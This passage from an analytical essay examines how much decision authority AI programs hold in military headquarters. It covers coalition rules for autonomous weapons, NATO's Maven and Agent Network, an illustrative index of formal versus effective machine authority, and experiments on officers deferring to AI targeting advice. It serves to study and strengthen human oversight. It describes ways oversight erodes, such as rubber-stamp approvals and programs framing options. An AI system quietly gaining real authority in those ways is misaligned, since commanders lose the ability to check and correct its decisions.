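It also doesn't refute C1, since contact and information change along with the decision-maker. To test C1, experimenters would have to hold both constant, which a working headquarters would have no reason to do.

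### Allies with different rules

Coalitions are harder to place in the space. In one scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, each ally has its own AI system, with national rules on the use of force, secrecy and authorisation. A coalition-level program combines their reports, coordinates intelligence sharing and supports joint decisions, which each country carries out through its own chain of command. The national systems send summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data.

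The allies have formally ceded little, because every country still commands its own forces, but what each ally knows about the others depends heavily on the coalition program. Suppose the divers' system reports a probable mine, with a warning that nobody should detonate it before a diver has checked for a gas pipeline. The program shortens this to "probable mine", and a frigate blows it up. An analyst looking only at who held the right to fire would find nothing wrong, because the frigate's country had kept that right, even though it acted without seeing the warning.

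The allies may also disagree about what a machine may do without human approval. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines three allies that share a network of sensors and weapons. One requires a person to authorise each attack, another lets machines attack within an area approved beforehand, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific permission. It is unclear whose rule applies when a machine proposes to fire before anyone can review the proposal.

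The scenario is invented, but NATO members do disagree about how much human control autonomous weapons need. Oktenli points out that Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejects lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, while American policy permits them subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI call for accountability and governability, but they set no common threshold.

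A cautious ally could therefore discover afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade. Nobody has designated in advance who would be responsible. Oktenli names three candidates: the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold.

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The shared system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and log which one it used, and the allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. Oktenli doubts that an overall commander could solve the problem, since autonomous systems are meant to act faster than a commander can decide. That is true at the moment of firing, but commanders and governments can choose a rule months earlier, and the proposal depends on their doing so.

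The most restrictive rule can be hard to identify. Suppose one ally lets machines fire only inside the strait, at any hostile vessel, and another lets them fire anywhere, but only at uncrewed vessels. Neither rule is stricter in every case. The safe solution is to allow an attack only if it satisfies every ally's rule, so machines could fire only at hostile uncrewed vessels inside the strait.

This default would give the most cautious ally a veto over what everyone's machines do on the shared network. The more permissive allies would in effect cede the right to act on their own rules, which is a move along SAS-065's decision-rights axis. They might not accept this for weapons that protect their crews. If a missile will hit a frigate in twenty seconds and the shared rule requires a person to approve each shot, the frigate's country has a strong reason to take its defences off the network,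 and the allies would then go back to dividing the water among themselves.

Two coalitions with the same allocation of rights, the same contacts and the same information would occupy the same point even if they set different thresholds for machine action. *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, from the US Air Force's Air University, lists two open research questions: how mosaic warfare should handle such differences in national rules of engagement, and what legally determines the nationality of an autonomous system. The second directly affects the ceding measure. If one ally owns a boat, another supplies its software and a third commands it, an analyst must settle which ally had the right to assign the boat before judging whether that right was ceded.

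### Agent Network and Maven

Public descriptions of two current systems give only enough information to place them partially in the approach space. The US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to Richard and colleagues, its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and the department has promised rigorous testing and oversight.

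This resembles the middle of the process that Clark and colleagues proposed, in which software prepares choices and a person picks one. The description implies that commanders keep the formal right to decide, but it does not establish how many options they see, how long they have, or whether they can ask for an option that isn't listed. Without those details, we can't tell whether Agent Network supports a commander who makes every important choice or one who mostly clicks on the first suggestion.

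NATO's Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, reached initial operating capability in 2026. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, reports that all 32 member nations have access to the system and can share information through it. Everyone in Allied Command Operations can use it, and NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation.

That is good evidence of an intention to move along the information axis, but having access to the system doesn't mean that staff use it. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, told Forces News that senior leaders support it but many officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint. If half the staff ignore the shared system, the headquarters has moved less far along the axis than their access suggests. Placing a headquarters on the other two axes requires knowing whether officers now contact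 one another directly instead of going through their superiors, and who can give orders based on what Maven shows them. A description of the software's features doesn't provide this information, because two headquarters could use the same system in completely different ways.

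## Measuring the authority machines hold in practice

To find out who decides in a headquarters, an observer has to look at individual decisions and establish who was supposed to make each one under the rules and who or what actually made it.

### Formal and effective authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They were writing about superiors and subordinates, and they listed overload, urgency and lenient rules among the things that affect a subordinate's real authority. An officer who approves a program's proposals during an attack may face all three.

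In their theory, a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, but the superior loses some control. A program needs no encouragement to work, so a commander who lets it gain real authority gives up control without getting more initiative in return, though the force may gain speed. The people around the program may also try less hard. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans modelled an organisation that wants a person to put effort into understanding the choices. To encourage that effort, the organisation becomes more likely to give the person the decision and invests less in making the AI reliable. This is theory, but the worry is realistic, since an officer whose program is nearly always right has little reason to study the chart.

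Machines have formal authority over the decisions that rules assign to them, and effective authority over the decisions they settle in practice. Rules can miss much of this effective authority. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not extend to software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. An official who counted only what the directive covers would leave out such software.

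The gap has become a political issue. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls on states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Neither statement gives a way to measure how much authority has moved to machines.

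This requires a test of when approval is real. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a good one, though it concerns laboratories. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it upward. In a military setting, this means having the time, information and power to change the decision.

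### An illustrative index

A simple index can turn this test into a number. It is only an illustration, not a NATO measure. For each class of decision *i*, let *n* be the number of decisions made, *w* a weight for their consequences, and *m* the share that the machine settled without a person having the time, information and power to change the result. Then

machine authority = Σ*wᵢnᵢmᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢnᵢ*

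For formal authority, *m* is the share that the rules assign to the machine.

On one day in the strait, for example, a planning program directs forty mine-hunting boats. The commander sets aims and limits. The rules require a person to approve each boat's assignment and each detonation of a suspected mine, but they let the program decide where each sonar points.

| Class of decision | *n* | *w* | *w* × *n* | Formal *m* | Effective *m* |
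|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims and limits | 4 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit assignments | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sensor assignments | 800 | 1 | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| Engagement approvals | 20 | 40 | 800 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weighted total is 2,800. The rules give the machine only the sensor assignments, so formal authority is 800 ÷ 2,800, or 28.6%. Effective authority is (900 + 800 + 400) ÷ 2,800, or 75%. Unit assignments account for about 32 of the 46 percentage points between the two figures, and engagement approvals for the other 14.

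Without weights, formal authority would be 78% and effective authority 97%, because the 800 sonar decisions would dominate the totals. But the weights can also distort the index. Suppose a lawyer argues that detonations deserve a weight of 80 instead of 40. Formal authority then falls to 22.2% and effective authority to 69.4%, which makes the force look less automated even though the machine settles exactly the same decisions as before. This happens because raising the weight of a class pulls the index toward that class's own value of *m*, which for engagements is 0.5, well below the overall 75%.

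The count also affects both measures. If the program starts pointing the sonars twice as often, *n* for sensors rises to 1,600, formal authority rises to 44.4% and effective authority to 80.6%, even though no rule has changed. The machine may be making more choices, or a programmer may have split each long sweep into two short ones.

For these reasons, the index is best for comparing the same force over time, using weights and counting rules that its staff fixed beforehand. The total should always be reported with the separate values of *m*, because a parliament that learns only that machines hold 75% of authority cannot know whether they are pointing sonars or destroying targets.

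The index is similar to the measure of decision rights in SAS-085's IMAGE simulation, but it covers machines instead of the collective and adds weights. In a simple count of rights holders, the program would be only one of the 44 participants in the strait.

### Estimating the machine's share

Formal *m* comes from reading orders and software settings. For effective *m*, the easiest condition to check is time. If a proper check takes *t* minutes and reviewers have *T* minutes in total, they can check at most *T* ÷ *t* decisions, so

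*m* ≥ 1 − *T* ÷ (*n* × *t*)

whenever there is more work than time. In the strait, suppose an officer needs six minutes to compare a boat's assignment with the chart and has two hours a day for the job. That allows 20 checks for 200 assignments, so *m* is at least 0.9. If the program doubles its output, the minimum rises to 0.95. Richard and colleagues describe this mechanism in force allocation, where the software's rate of production, and not the size of the staff, determines how many items each officer has to watch. The time to intervene is then shortest when operations are busiest.

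Real headquarters are moving in this direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 probably never reviewed a target, so the number of reviewers may have fallen by less than a factor of a hundred. Even so, such a large reduction in staff is a good reason to measure how much time the remaining people have.

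The formula treats all 200 assignments alike, which may exaggerate the machine's authority. An officer who can check only 20 may pick the boats nearest the shipping lane, where mistakes do the most harm. It is better to put those boats in a separate class, with a higher weight and a lower *m*.

Logs should record both how long the reviewer took and how long the reviewer could have taken. An approval after three seconds counts toward *m* if the program was going to act after four seconds, but not if the officer had ten minutes. In the strait, 10 of the 20 requests to detonate a mine might leave less time than a check requires, which gives the 0.5 in the table.

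Without such records, it is hard to judge systems already in use. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests people to target in Gaza, said officers had only seconds to review each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, people made the crucial choice earlier, when they set that level, and timing each approval would not capture it.

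Information and power need separate checks. An officer who sees only the words "probable mine", and not the sonar image, cannot review the classification, however long the program waits. As a check on power, logs should show whether rejected proposals stayed rejected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers software that AI models build and test, recommends regular drills to time how quickly people can halt the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that where managers judge staff by throughput, staff must be able to override the system without harming their careers. An officer whose promotion depends on clearing the queue has less power to reject proposals than the rules suggest.

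### Why acceptance rates mislead

The easiest figure to obtain is the share of recommendations that people accept. Richard and colleagues argue that when people approve almost everything, the system in effect takes over the decision. But they also observe that approval rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine, and the acceptance rate cannot distinguish between these causes.

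Suppose the program is wrong in 2% of its recommendations, and three officers review them.

| Officer | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 100% | 10% | 98.2% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The careful officer and the one who approves everything differ by less than two points. The third officer looks the most independent but is nearly useless. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about high correction rates, and recommends combining them with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spent and close review of individual cases.

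*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the ground that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This test is fair only when the operator reviews many decisions. If the program is wrong 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that a day's 20 engagement requests contain no errors, and a perfect reviewer would override nothing. With 200 assignments and a 2% error rate, the chance of a day without errors is under 2%, so a day without overrides should raise suspicion.

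Inserting errors deliberately solves much of this problem, because the testers know which recommendations are wrong. In an exercise, they might have the program label a rock as a mine, or send a boat across a ferry route, and count how often officers notice. The errors have to resemble those the program really makes, and they should be rare, because officers who expect an error in every third message will check more carefully than they do at work.

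A missed error may still mean either that the officer could have caught it but didn't try, or that the display omitted information the officer needed. To tell which, testers can show the officer the same case again on the same display, with unlimited time and an instruction to look for a fault. If the officer still misses the error, either the information or the officer's skill was inadequate. If the officer now finds it and the original time limit was generous, the officer could have caught it the first time but deferred to the machine. Testers should report that deference separately, because *m* measures whether people could have changed a decision, not whether they tried.

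A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often officers catch errors. If they catch 10 of 20 inserted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 30% to 70%. Varying *m* for engagements over the same range moves effective authority in the strait from 69% to 81%, so reporting it as exactly 75% would overstate the test's precision.

Reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing cannot replace direct measurement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident even as they missed defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. A machine's accuracy also does not determine how much checking it needs. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points,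 but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Estimates also go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then drifted back. An analyst who measured the tool's influence in its first months would have overestimated its lasting effect. In a headquarters, staff could just as easily defer to a machine more over time, as they get used to approving its recommendations.

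### Experiments on people reviewing AI advice

Several recent experiments have tested how people respond to AI advice about targets. Whether participants could check the advice explains the apparent contradictions between the experiments' results.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from a nine-country survey in 2022. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds per image. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which might be wrong, and they could change their answer. Each person completed ten rounds.

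On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at first, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 3.9% understates deference to wrong advice, because its base includes all the rounds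 in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures are more useful for estimating deference, and cadets still do much better than the public.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made almost no difference to them. The public hardly responded to the level of testing or the type of adviser. Training may explain the cadets' results, but they also did better in the practice rounds, and the two surveys were three years apart.

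Australian officer cadets relied even more on their own eyes. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets operate a simulated remote gun in 2024. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who was approaching friendly troops with an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and these labels could be correct or incorrect.

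The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets discounted the labels because the briefing had warned that they could be wrong. The experiment could detect large effects, such as the effect of swapping the rifle for a camera, but its estimates for the labels were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The labels also named objects only and did not recommend shooting.

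In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. With the symbol still hidden, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though they did not know this. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

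In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Those who changed their answers had initially rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them.

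By the definition of *m*, these participants had the power to reject the advice and as much time as they wanted, but no information to check it against. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting procedures, so the 58.3% should not be used in any army's index. The result does show that a right to refuse can be nearly worthless when a person can check a machine's advice only against memory.

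The largest study involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The study's abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to rely on software.

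The lower approval rate for AI intelligence is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it reflects a preference between sources and does not establish how often people would catch a wrong recommendation, because they could be more suspicious of the software and still miss most of its mistakes.

The experiments suggest that people mostly resist wrong advice when they can see the evidence for themselves and often follow it when they can't, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure. None of them resembled a shift with 200 approvals. The three experiments that report the number of rounds had only 10 or 12, and their advisers were wrong far more often than a useful military system would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of deference when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.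 Laboratory results may therefore understate how much wrong advice a tired officer would let through. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness in the wider field, where most work either uses artificial checking tasks or has no data.

### Chosen options and unused rights

The index can be 0 even for a decision that the machine has largely shaped. Suppose the program offers the commander three search plans every morning, and the commander has an hour to study them and can reject them all. Under the definition, *m* is 0. But if all three plans avoid the eastern channel, the program has decided that nobody will search it that day, and the commander may never notice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this case and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even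 though managers keep final approval.

The commander's lack of information is a fair reason to raise *m* if someone can name what was missing. But every summary leaves something out, and if any omission counted, *m* would be 1 for every decision based on a report.

A better method is to have officers write down their own plan before they see the program's list. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* both recommend recording a human judgement first, mainly to keep reviewers alert, but the records can also help measure the program's influence. If the staff's preferred plan was missing from the program's list on 15 of 60 mornings, and the commander chose from the list each time, the program's selection probably affected the decision. The program's options may also have been better than the staff's plan, so someone has to examine those 15 cases.

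The facts shown to the commander need a similar check. Testers can give a second team the raw reports and compare that team's picture of the strait with the one on the commander's screen. This takes a lot of resources, so a headquarters could do it only for a sample of important decisions.

The number of options can also change what a force does. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces fifty a day, or about 18,000 a year. Armies have often held back partly because they could not find enough targets. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding. If officers still reviewed every target properly, *m* would stay at 0 and the index would not show the change.

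The opposite difficulty arises when people hold rights they do not use. An officer with ten minutes, a clear sonar image and full authority may approve everything the program proposes without reading it. The index gives the machine no authority in this case, although its choice stands every time. That is defensible, because agreeing with the program does not transfer the officer's rights to it. The officer could intervene tomorrow without asking anyone, and an Edge organisation depends on such rights.

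But an officer can lose the ability to use a right. After a year of approving without reading, the officer may no longer be able to recognise a mine on a sonar image, and *m* should then rise even though the rules and time limits are the same. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise the task without the machine and that testers measure their unaided catch rate. If that rate is falling, reviewers are losing the ability to use their right.

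### Levels of automation

The best-known alternative is the ten-level scale that Alberts reviewed. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set it out in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
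| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Acts and informs a person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts and informs a person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people |

Parasuraman and his co-authors also distinguished four functions that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The program in the strait could be at level 7 for gathering sonar data and level 5 for detonating mines.

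The scale has a separate level for narrowing the options to a few, so a commander who picks from three plans selected by a program counts as working with automation, whereas the index is zero in that case. Treating information separately also lets an analyst record that a program chooses which facts people see.

Richard and colleagues review research that found a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. Designers can use this finding before building a system or recording any of its decisions.

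The scale is much worse at describing how a system is used in practice. Boat assignments in the strait are at level 5 on paper, since a person approves each one. But 90% of them are approved without being checked, so the arrangement works more like level 7, in which the program acts and then informs someone. Level 6 allows a limited time for a veto but doesn't specify how long. The levels also don't measure how many decisions a machine makes or how much they matter.

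The approach space covers contact and information, which Alberts found missing from such scales, as well as the relations among many participants. For example, two versions of the mine-clearing force could both have the program at level 5. In one, the divers' leader can see the sonar images and call the frigates directly. In the other, every report and request goes through the program. The two forces have the same automation level but occupy different places in the approach space. A mistaken label is more likely to go uncorrected in the second force because nobody else is in a position to question it.

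Unlike the index and the automation scale, the approach space can therefore help explain a high value of *m*. If officers keep missing a certain kind of error, the cause may be that the person who would recognise it never receives the image, or has no direct contact with the person who approves the detonation. In that case, opening a channel to the divers might help, but giving the approving officer more time would not help much.
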